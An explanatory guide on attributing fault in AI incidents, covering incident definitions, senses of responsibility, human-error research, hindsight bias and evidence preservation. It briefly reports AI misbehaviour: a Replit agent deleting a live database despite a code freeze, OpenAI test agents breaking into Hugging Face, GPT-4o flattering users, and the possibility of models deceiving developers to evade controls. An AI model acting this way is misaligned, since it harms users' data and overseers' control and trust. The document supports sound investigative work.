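# How to attribute fault in failures of human and AI interaction

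## What an attribution says, and what it is used for

In February 2026 the Financial Times traced an outage at Amazon's cloud business to the company's own AI coding tool. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. The two accounts may describe the same chain of events, because the newspaper also reported, according to Reuters, that engineers had allowed the tool to make the changes.

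An attribution is a statement that links a harm to the people, organisations or machines that helped cause it. Companies write them in post-mortems, regulators in case files, lawyers in pleadings, journalists in headlines, and editors of public databases in short summaries. Some attributions name only contributing factors, which are conditions or acts that made the harm possible or more likely, whether or not anyone is to blame. Others also assign fault, which means judging that a party fell short of what could fairly be expected of it. Everyday phrases such as "the operator caused it" do not distinguish between the two, which causes many of the problems with attributions.

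### What counts as an AI incident

Two definitions of an AI incident are in wide use. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, covers any alleged harm or near miss in which an AI system is "implicated", whether it affects people, property or the environment (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a narrower definition, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, "directly or indirectly", to one of these harms: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights,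 or damage to property, communities or the environment.

The first difference is that the AIID includes "alleged" harms, so an accusation in a lawsuit can be enough for an event to count, whereas the OECD's wording describes a harm that took place. The gap is narrower in practice because the OECD's monitor takes its incidents from the news.

The AIID includes near misses but defines them strictly. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, Atherton and McGregor would usually leave the event out because a built-in safeguard worked. The OECD classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm separately, under the term "AI hazard".

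The definitions also differ on how the system must connect to the harm. For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor use a version of the but-for test, under which a system is "implicated" unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They warn editors that "implicated" does not mean that the system was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law, or that anyone has proved a defect. The test also does not single out the model's output, because in most incidents the user's request and the deployer's settings would pass it too.

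*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and shows that laws tend to cover narrower events. The EU AI Act sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days for "serious incidents", all of which are harms that have already happened. California's SB 53 also covers one kind of event before anyone is harmed, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The OECD's wording, with near misses marked as such, is probably the best starting point for attribution, because it lists development, use and malfunction side by side and so does not presume that something in the system broke.

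### The parties

The developer builds the model or product. The deployer configures it and puts it into service, which includes deciding what the system may do without approval and what its users can see or undo. The user gives it a task or relies on its output. An affected third party is harmed without having built, run or used the system. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, such as deleting files or sending messages, rather than only producing text for a person to read. A product's name is a poor guide to whether it is an agent, and Atherton and McGregor want evidence of what the system did before an editor applies the tag.

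One organisation can fill several of these roles. In 2018 a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber ATG had developed the automated driving system and was running the car, so it was both developer and deployer. The safety driver behind the wheel was the user, and the pedestrian was the third party. The AIID defines "deployer" differently, as anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, so a count of deployers there does not by itself separate the company that set the permissions from the employee who typed the request.

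### Four senses of "responsible"

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety-critical AI systems, uses four senses of "responsibility" that go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, or a salient factor in it. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. Legal responsibility is liability to pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment.

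An invented case shows how they can differ. A medical practice uses an AI agent to manage its bookings. A receptionist asks it to cancel Maria Silva's appointment. The practice has two patients with that name, and the screen shows only names. The agent cancels the wrong appointment, a scan the other Maria Silva was due to have that afternoon.

- The receptionist is causally responsible, since without her request the scan would have gone ahead. She followed her instructions, nobody had given her the job of checking identities, and neither blame nor liability follows.
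- The practice manager has role responsibility for reviewing the agent's cancellations each evening. She did so that evening, as the schedule required, when the scan slot had already passed. She had the duty and played no part in the harm.
- One of the partners works at another site and had no say in buying or running the agent. If the law of the place makes partners answer for the practice's debts, he may owe a share of the compensation all the same.
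- An engineer at the developer had watched the agent confuse namesakes at another customer and told nobody. Reporting faults was not his task and no statute required it, but many people would blame him.

The engineer's silence was also a cause, and this is not particular to the example. Ryan and colleagues note that causal responsibility is generally thought necessary, but not sufficient, for moral responsibility. Legal responsibility does not require causal responsibility, because the law can hold one party vicariously liable for what another did.

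The agent was a cause of the failure, and it performed its task badly. Ryan and colleagues argue that it cannot bear the other two kinds of responsibility, moral and legal, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. "The AI did it" can therefore be true as a statement about cause without settling who should answer for the harm. The nearest human often takes the blame. Ryan and colleagues call an operator a "liability sink" when she is blamed for outputs that she did not create and may not have understood.

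### Four uses, four standards

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses of incident information that include preventing a repeat, spotting new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Attributions have about four uses: preventing a repeat, building statistics, deciding on discipline or redress, and settling liability. These uses diverge because the word "cause" serves several purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes forward-looking, explanatory and attributive purposes. For the forward-looking purpose, the cause is the whole set of conditions that together produce an outcome. For the explanatory purpose, it is the condition in that set that best accounts for the event. The attributive purpose is to fix how far an agent is responsible for what followed.

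To prevent future failures, a safety team needs to identify every contributing condition that it could change. It can act on a factor that it only suspects, because a wrong suspicion usually adds just one unnecessary safeguard. The team does not need to rank the factors by blame.

When attributions are used for statistics, different people need to code similar events in the same way. One wrong entry makes little difference in a table of a thousand, but routinely coding doubtful cases as user error would skew every total. Consistency is hard to achieve. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators who applied one of the AIID's classification schemes still differed after repeated work on its definitions and examples. Even perfect coding would not turn counts into safety rates, because rates also require a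 measure of how much people used each system.

Discipline penalizes a named person, so it requires more than suspicion. The evidence has to show what that person knew, what the job required and what the alternatives were. Redress can require less evidence, since a company can refund a customer without first deciding who was at fault. However, discipline and redress tend to come up together. In *Just culture*, Dekker observes that questions of "whose fault?" and of compensation now follow almost every accident, and argues that some forms of accountability do more for safety than others.

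Liability has the most formal standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts typically ask first whether the conduct was a cause in fact, and then whether it was a "proximate" cause, which depends on legal limits on how far responsibility reaches. In common-law systems, a civil claimant must usually show that the causal link is more likely than not, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A court rules only on the claims and parties before it.

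The Tempe crash shows how much this can leave out. Ryan and colleagues list eight findings about it and mark seven as causal contributions. Four of the seven concern Uber ATG: it barely monitored the driver's attention, inadequately analysed the risks of an experimental system, had deactivated the automated braking system and lacked a safety culture. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled the family's civil claim out of court, so Ryan and colleagues record its liability for all four as "not tested". The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, so someone who knew only the legal outcome would take the crash for one person's failure.

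For the cancelled scan, the four uses would produce four different entries.

| Use | "The cause" | Enough to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a repeat | Names without birth dates on the screen; no confirmation step; a review that comes too late | A replay of the request on a test copy, or a reasonable suspicion |
| Building statistics | One or more values from a fixed list, such as "contributing factor" | The same coding rule that other records follow |
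| Discipline or redress | No failing by the receptionist; a scan that the practice owed and did not provide | Staff instructions, the screen as she saw it, the booking log |
| Settling liability | A breach of duty that made the patient's illness worse | Medical evidence that the delay more likely than not changed the outcome |

### Press reports and investigated accidents

Aviation law keeps some of these uses separate. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for accident investigation, *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate every civil aviation accident and determine the probable cause. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of the Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages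 over the accident, a rule that dates from a 1958 statute.

Investigators also examine the wreckage. In its final report on one helicopter crash, the NTSB says it found no mechanical failure in the airframe or engine, discusses carburettor ice as a possibility, and states that it could not determine why the engine lost power. Its statement of probable cause nevertheless begins with the pilot's failure to maintain control. An investigation can therefore still attribute a failure to the last person to act, but its report shows readers what remains unknown.

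The public records of AI incidents are not produced by any comparable routine. The AIID's human editors sort submitted reports into incidents, and the database held more than 750 incidents by 2024. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news outlets and applies the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository takes submissions from the public and includes events that only might have caused harm. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify each incident and list possible causes from the AIID's raw reports.

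Most entries in these collections therefore rest on press reports, legal allegations and companies' own disclosures. A "cause" in the MIT tracker is usually a model's interpretation of a journalist's account. Atherton and McGregor say that the AI Incident Database (AIID) does not independently adjudicate every factual claim, and that an incident's title is not a finding of liability or technical causation. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts cannot be established. Logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and the surviving evidence may never show whether the harm would have happened without the system. They still support recording incidents, and point out that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. Aviation's safety record gives their view some support. According to the AIID, air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly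 because of the industry's continual self-examination.

Someone attributing fault for an AI incident usually has less to work with than an air investigator, so the order of work is important. The first step is to distrust the label "human error", because people often accept it without an investigation. The next is to secure the evidence before anyone names a cause. The investigator can then trace what the model, the user, the deployer and the developer each contributed, and ask whether the design encouraged the user's mistake. Coding the event for a database and deciding who should answer for it come after this, because both depend on the findings. The last step is to check the source of the account, since the party that reports an incident often has a stake in how others read it. Readers can try the whole sequence on the Amazon outage, where the company under scrutiny also supplied the label.

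## Why "human error" is a weak finding

Amazon's "user error" is a recent version of "pilot error" and "operator error". All three are forms of "human error", a label that people apply afterward to an action that did not achieve what someone intended or required. The label does not explain why the action fell short, and since the 1940s safety researchers have argued that an investigation that stops there has barely begun.

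### From pilot error to cockpit design

During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied bomber pilots who raised the landing gear on the runway when they meant to raise the flaps. The two controls sat close together and felt alike. Chapanis gave them knobs of different shapes, and pilots still tell controls apart by touch, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022).

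In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, at the Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, took the same approach to a much larger set of mistakes. They used interviews and written reports to gather 460 accounts of errors in operating aircraft controls, then sorted them by what had gone wrong. In about half, the pilot had used one control in place of another. Mistakes that would have looked like separate lapses by careless individuals fell into a few kinds, many of which suggested a problem with where a designer had put a lever or which way it moved. Fitts and Jones also collected 270 errors in reading instruments, and wrote in the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) that they wanted to find ways to design instruments that would reduce accidents.

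The method had limits. Pilots who died could not describe their mistakes, and without a count of flights, nobody could work out how often a given layout led to trouble. The reports also could not show that any particular pilot had taken proper care. They were useful because they showed pilots repeating the same mistakes. When many trained people make the same mistake with the same lever, carelessness is a poor explanation, and telling pilots to concentrate is unlikely to help much.

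### Active failures and latent conditions

The British psychologist James Reason gave this idea its most widely used form. He distinguished active failures, which are unsafe acts close in time to the harm, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses in design or organisation that existed before it. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* links active failures to a system's "sharp end", where nurses, pilots and engineers do the work, and latent conditions to its "blunt end", where managers and regulators decide how they will do it. In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes. *It is time to talk about people* explains that one layer usually stops what another lets through, and that harm follows when the holes line up.

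In May 2016, a Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a lorry crossed the road in front of it. Autopilot steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching. The car did not brake, and its driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports that the NTSB acknowledged errors by both the lorry driver and the Tesla driver, but also found that the car's design allowed the driver to disengage for long periods and that the system could not identify a lorry crossing its path. A finding of "driver error" alone would have been accurate but incomplete, and would not have identified anything for Tesla to change.

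Dobbe draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who writes, "Operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs." In *Behind Human Error* (1994), David Woods and colleagues treat "error" as a judgement that people make once they know how things turned out. On this view, an investigator identifies an error by comparing what someone did with what now looks right, rather than discovering it as she would a cracked pipe.

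Dekker distinguishes an "old view" of investigations from a "new view". The old view holds that systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to them, so the remedy is to discipline, retrain or replace those people. The new view treats error as a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. Its working rule, often called local rationality, is that what people did made sense to them at the time, given what they knew, what they were trying to do and where their attention was. An investigator who cannot explain why an action made sense to the person who took it probably does not yet understand the action.

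Suppose a user approved an AI agent's command, and the command deleted a folder of records. An old-view investigator would report that she failed to read the command. An investigator who followed Dekker's rule would ask how many commands she had approved that day, how many had been harmless, whether the screen showed what the command would delete, and how long her employer expected each approval to take. The answers might not excuse her, but they would describe conditions her employer could change.

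### Stop rules

Every cause has earlier causes, so every investigator has to stop somewhere. Few reports state the rule that decided where.

A finding of human error can partly reflect the accident model the investigator used. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that a model's assumptions shape the steps of an analysis and, through them, its results. The review's clearest example is the domino model of the 1930s, which represents an accident as five falling dominoes: a person's social environment, a personal fault, the unsafe act or condition it leads to, the accident and the injury. An investigator who fills in a form based on this model has to enter a personal fault, and will usually find one. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel summed up the problem as "what you look for is what you find". His point also applies to newer models, since an investigator who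 looks for holes in an organisation's defences will find those too.

Hollnagel and others have also described how, in practice, investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of cause, a problem they know how to fix, or someone to blame, or when they run out of time or evidence. "Human error" meets several of these conditions at once, because the cause is familiar, retraining is a cheap fix, and there is an identifiable person to blame. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises Reason's argument that blaming individuals is easier and more satisfying than targeting institutions.

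Investigators are probably more tempted to stop early when an incident involves AI. A log records the user's approval with a name and a time, but the decision to ship a vague approval screen may have left no record outside the company that made it. An investigator who follows the best-documented trail will therefore arrive at the user. She can guard against this by writing down why she stopped. Readers will understand "We did not look further because the developer would not share its logs" very differently from "the cause was user error", even when both rest on the same evidence.

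### Hindsight and outcome bias

Most people who judge an incident already know how it ended. Fischhoff tested how this affects their judgement in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave Israeli students short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence giving one outcome as the true one, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

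In one run, students without the extra sentence gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who believed that the British had won also rated the line that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as more relevant, at 5.8 out of 7, against 4.3 among students who did not know the result. In the same way, a log entry that nobody had reason to notice on the day can look like an obvious warning a week later.

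Telling people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce its influence. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. In a third, 94 students had to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points too high. This task resembles what an investigator does when she asks what a user should have foreseen.

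Attempts to repeat the second experiment have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and a moderate to large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference among 431 Brazilians in their main test, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The register's description of the other failure, from 2024, is almost identical to its description of this one, so the two may rest on the same data. The size of hindsight bias in this kind of experiment is uncertain, so an investigator should not assume that it distorts every judgement by ten points.

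The evidence for a related problem, outcome bias, is firmer. Hindsight bias affects how likely an outcome seems to have been, whereas outcome bias affects how good a decision seems, even when the judge knows the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a series of medical cases. In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy, though 8% of patients die from it. The students had the same information as the physician. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

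The original study had only twenty students, and each saw both versions of the case. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and registered their plan in advance. The effect was larger than in the original, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision lower when the patient died.

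Experts also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw only one version. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

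Outcomes are still evidence in some cases. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign that the risk was higher. They add that this applies especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Many AI incidents are like this, because the company under scrutiny also holds the logs. A reviewer may then fairly treat the harm as some evidence of higher risk, but should stop doing so once the records show what the company or the user could have known.

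### Blame shared between people and machines

After the Williston crash, rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) reports that there turned out to be no evidence for this. Awad, Levine and colleagues wanted to know whether the press had blamed the driver by chance or whether people generally blame the driver when a person and a car share control.

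Participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver, and it made little difference whether that driver was human. In other stories, both drivers failed: the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing. Participants then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility.

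The machine's rating also depended on its partner. A machine that drove towards the pedestrian scored 68 when another machine was supposed to step in and 57 when a person was, although it behaved identically in both stories. The direction of the gap between human and machine is better established than its size. The gap was 17 points in each of the first two studies but under 3 in the last and largest, which had 2,000 participants.

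Research on office work has found a similar pattern. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, described to participants a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications. An internal investigation blamed the team, but nothing in the story indicated which member had made the mistake. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members. When the harm was minor, they gave a human employee 65 points out of 100 if the other member was an AI system and 54 if it was a second human. The gap was slightly larger when the harm was serious.

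People who imagined themselves as the employee also accepted more responsibility if their partner was an AI. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured perceived autonomy. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their four studies, which had 1,801 participants in total, and the first result was only narrowly significant, but the effect appeared in all four. Since the story contained no evidence against either member, the extra responsibility assigned to the human came from participants' assumptions about people and machines.

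Blame can depend more on what each party did than on whether it is human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the roles of a person and an AI system in a story about hacking banks. One party asked only for money, and the other decided independently to steal it. Participants assigned more causality and blame to the party that did the hacking, whether it was the human or the AI. This fits the car study, in which people put more blame on the driver who had erred when only one had. The tendency to blame the human more seems to appear mainly when both parties have failed or when nobody knows which one did, and many real incidents start out that way.

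Some people do blame the machine, but they usually don't blame it alone. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) describes interviews about scenes of AI systems behaving badly. For every scene, some interviewees also faulted the human user, often for not walking away or switching to another model, and others blamed the programmer.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign an AI system's share of the blame when the law says it cannot bear any. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI. Of those who passed the attention checks, 36% gave some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one participant first gave 10%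 to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the system, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. That figure overstates the shift, because it includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift in 27% when they used a stricter measure that allows for this. The participants also worked alone online and did not deliberate as a jury would. Even so, an editor or a court that stops accepting "the AI did it" should not assume that the blame will pass to the company that deployed the AI.

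The same experiment gives some reason to think that structured questions help. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When these answers differed between two parties, participants assigned at least as much fault to the party with more yes answers in 84% of comparisons, against 58% expected by chance. Their overall verdicts were therefore fairly consistent with their answers to the narrower questions, and an investigator can check those answers against evidence.

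### Objections to the new view

One objection is that the new view leaves nobody responsible. If the operator's action was a product of her environment, then the same is true of her manager's actions and of the decision by the executive who set the manager's budget, so the argument appears to excuse all of them.

The usual reply is that explaining an action is different from excusing it. Reconstructing what someone knew and could have done provides the facts needed to judge fault fairly, and sometimes those facts are damning. An engineer who disables a safety check he knows is essential, because he wants to leave early, has also done something that made sense to him at the time. The substitution test, which asks whether a comparable person in the same position would probably have done the same, can distinguish him from the user who approved her fortieth harmless-looking command, though judging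 either of them still requires evidence. This reply is sound but incomplete, because the new view has no standard for separating reasonable mistakes from blameworthy ones. That standard has to come from elsewhere, such as the rules organisations use to decide on discipline.

Critics also argue that "the system" can be as empty a label as "the operator". A report that blames "organisational factors" may name nothing that anyone can change, and it can suit a company that would rather not name a manager. Remote causes are also harder to prove. Almost every organisation has some weak supervision or a delayed upgrade, so an investigator who looks for latent conditions after an accident will find them, whether or not they made a difference. Hindsight makes those conditions look more obvious. Reason came to share part of this worry, and in the late 1990s he wrote that the search for causes distant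 in time and place from the accident may have gone too far.

Findings about systems should meet the same standard that critics of "human error" apply to findings about people. Investigators should name a specific condition, identify who could have changed it, and give some reason to think that changing it would have mattered. In the Tempe crash, "Uber ATG had deactivated the automated braking system" nearly meets that standard. "Uber ATG lacked a safety culture" does not meet it until someone specifies which practices were missing and how their absence contributed to the crash.

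Researchers also disagree about whether to classify errors at all. Dekker and Hollnagel have both criticised schemes that sort errors into types, arguing that a category such as "skill-based error" mostly renames what it is supposed to explain. The best-known scheme is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for American military aviation from Reason's model. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Its defenders reply that an air force cannot compare hundreds of narrative reports, or find out whether new training worked, unless someone codes the reports consistently.

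Fitts and Jones reached their conclusion by classifying errors, which supports the defenders on this point. Their categories have also lasted fairly well. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied them to mistakes in flying, driving and using computers, and found that the categories for control errors carried over better than those for errors in reading instruments. "Used the wrong control" directs attention to the controls, whereas "inattention" directs it back to the person. A classification scheme is useful if its categories lead to conditions that someone can examine, and if coding a human action does not end the investigation.

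### Whether "AI error" is any better

"AI error" has the same basic weakness, since it means only that an output or action was wrong. "Hallucination", the usual word for fluent output that is false or has no basis in the sources, has this weakness too. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI assistant for a child's dose and gets a figure that is too high. The model may have made up the number, or it may have correctly copied it from an outdated leaflet that a search tool supplied. The deployer may have shortened the documents to save money and cut the line about children, or the pharmacist may have left out the patient's age. Someone who sees only the wrong dose could call any of these a hallucination, but each needs a different fix.

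"The agent went rogue" goes further, because it adds a motive. It suggests that the system pursued its own aim against its instructions, which takes much more evidence to show than that it did something harmful. An agent with broad permissions and a vague request can cause the same damage while doing what it was told.

These labels can also end an investigation too early. Dobbe argues that developers should expect AI models to fail, and that the test is whether the safeguards around them work. He gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, who had used a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe examines how officials used the scores, what a false accusation would do to a family, and how a family could dispute it. An investigator who stopped at "algorithmic error" would miss these questions. A more accurate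 model would have led to fewer false accusations, but any family still accused would have faced the same obstacles.

AI error differs from human error in several ways, some of which make it harder to excuse ending an investigation at "AI error". Nobody can put a pilot back in the same cockpit with no memory of the crash. But a developer that has kept the right records can run the same model on the same input a hundred times, then change one instruction and run it again. So a label that might be the best available guess about a person is often, for a model, a hypothesis that someone could test in an afternoon.

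Blaming a person also has different side effects from blaming a model. Safety researchers worry that people who expect punishment will hide their mistakes. Calling a model's output an error does not discourage the model from reporting the next one, because it has no job to lose, but the company that sells it may have reasons not to disclose errors.

Local rationality is harder to apply to a model than to a person. An investigator can usually assume that a person had ordinary goals, such as finishing the shift without hurting anyone, and can ask what they were thinking. The investigator can recover the instructions, documents and tools a model had, but cannot assume it had a humanlike reason for acting. The model's own explanation is another output, and it may not describe what caused the action. It is more useful to ask which inputs, permissions and training made the action likely.

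The other major difference is scale. A tired nurse's slip affects the patients on her ward, whereas a weakness in a widely used model is present in every product built on it. In Reason's terms, the wrong output may be an active failure, but the weakness behind it is a latent condition that the developer created and every deployer took on. That weakness is more like the badly placed levers that Fitts and Jones studied than any one pilot's mistake.

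## Securing the evidence before naming a cause

To test a suspected cause by rerunning a model, an investigator needs a copy of what the model received, and that copy may not last long. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a platform that builds and hosts software from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's project, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). He had ordered a code freeze, which meant that nothing should change. Lemkin got the data back and wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, that Replit's rollback function had worked. According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context". The rollback could therefore have erased part of the record of how the deletion happened.

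### The first days

Before anyone repairs the system, a reviewer should export the conversation, the logs, the agent's permissions and the state of the affected files, and suspend the agent's access without deleting its account. If a hospital needs its records back within the hour, someone can still take a quick export first, then note what they change and when. The reviewer should also ask the developer, in writing, to stop routine deletion of the logs and keep the model version available. After a serious incident, EU law can also restrict changes to the system.

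The next step is to build a timeline in one time zone, with a source for every entry. It should start well before the harm, because the decisive event may be a permission granted months earlier or a model update the night before. Press reports are an unreliable basis for the timeline. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked 253 records of agent incidents against the most detailed sources the researchers could open. It confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually in a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

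Even the developer's records may lack basic details. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the transcripts they received gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so they had to estimate the missing times themselves.

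For each entry, the reviewer then records what each party could see at that moment: the text on the user's screen, the contents of the model's context, and any alerts that reached the deployer or the developer. Every line looks equally prominent in a server log, whether it appeared in red on the user's screen or was never sent outside the data centre. Recording what each party could see before asking what went wrong partly protects against the hindsight effects that Fischhoff measured.

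The public record of the Replit deletion would fill only some of the columns. Lemkin knew about the freeze. A message from the agent, quoted by Hackaday (2025), cites a project file with the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and the company then began to separate development and production databases automatically. These accounts do not establish whether Lemkin's screen had shown that development work could reach the live data. The Stack notes that he did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

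A first review can leave some questions open. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could publish the basic facts sooner.

### The evidence, item by item

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) has the most useful list of records for agent incidents. The list covers activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools, and matches each item to the system, contextual or cognitive factors it could reveal. It is thorough about the agent but has no separate entries for approval steps, warnings or the user's training, so the table below adds them.

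| Evidence | Question it settles | Usual holder | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full prompts, with earlier turns and attached files | What did the user ask for, and what limits did they set? | User, deployer, developer | Personal data; short retention |
| System prompt | What standing instructions did the agent have? | Deployer, developer | Trade secrecy |
| Pages, emails and documents the agent read | Did false, outdated or malicious text reach the model? | Deployer, developer | Other people's private data |
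| Model version, settings and change log | Which model acted, and had an update changed it? | Developer | Trade secrecy; retired models |
| Logs of the scaffolding (the code around the model) | Did this code cut or alter what the model received or produced? | Whoever built the agent | Trade secrecy |
| Tool calls, results and errors | What did the agent do, in what order, and what came back? | Deployer, tool provider | Passwords and customer data in the logs |
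| Reasoning traces | What did the model write before it acted? | Developer | Trade secrecy; personal data |
| Permissions and where they came from | Who made the action possible? | Deployer, user | Security rules |
| Approval steps offered and taken | Could a person have stopped the action, and what did they approve? | Deployer | Nobody logged them |
| Warnings as they appeared on screen | What could the user have known? | Deployer, user | A later version has replaced the screen |
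| Training and instructions for the user | What had the employer told the user to check? | Employer | Staff confidentiality |

A log may not show where an agent's permissions came from. It may show that an agent's command to delete a shared drive succeeded, but not whether the user had given the agent administrator rights that morning or the IT department had given them to every agent a year before. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record how an agent got access to each tool, including whether it used the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it had created itself. They also want developers to record the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

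Change logs matter because updates can have effects their makers did not expect. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later suggested that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" might have caused this in combination. Without the change log, an outsider could have established little more than when the model's behavior changed.

Usually, no single party holds all the records. The Replit agent ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models, so its records could have been spread across Lemkin, Replit and Anthropic. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers may be unable to monitor what users put into a model's context. They also recommend preserving organisational records, such as documented safeguards and procedures for approving or escalating decisions, because a technical log will not record who decided that the agent needed no approval.

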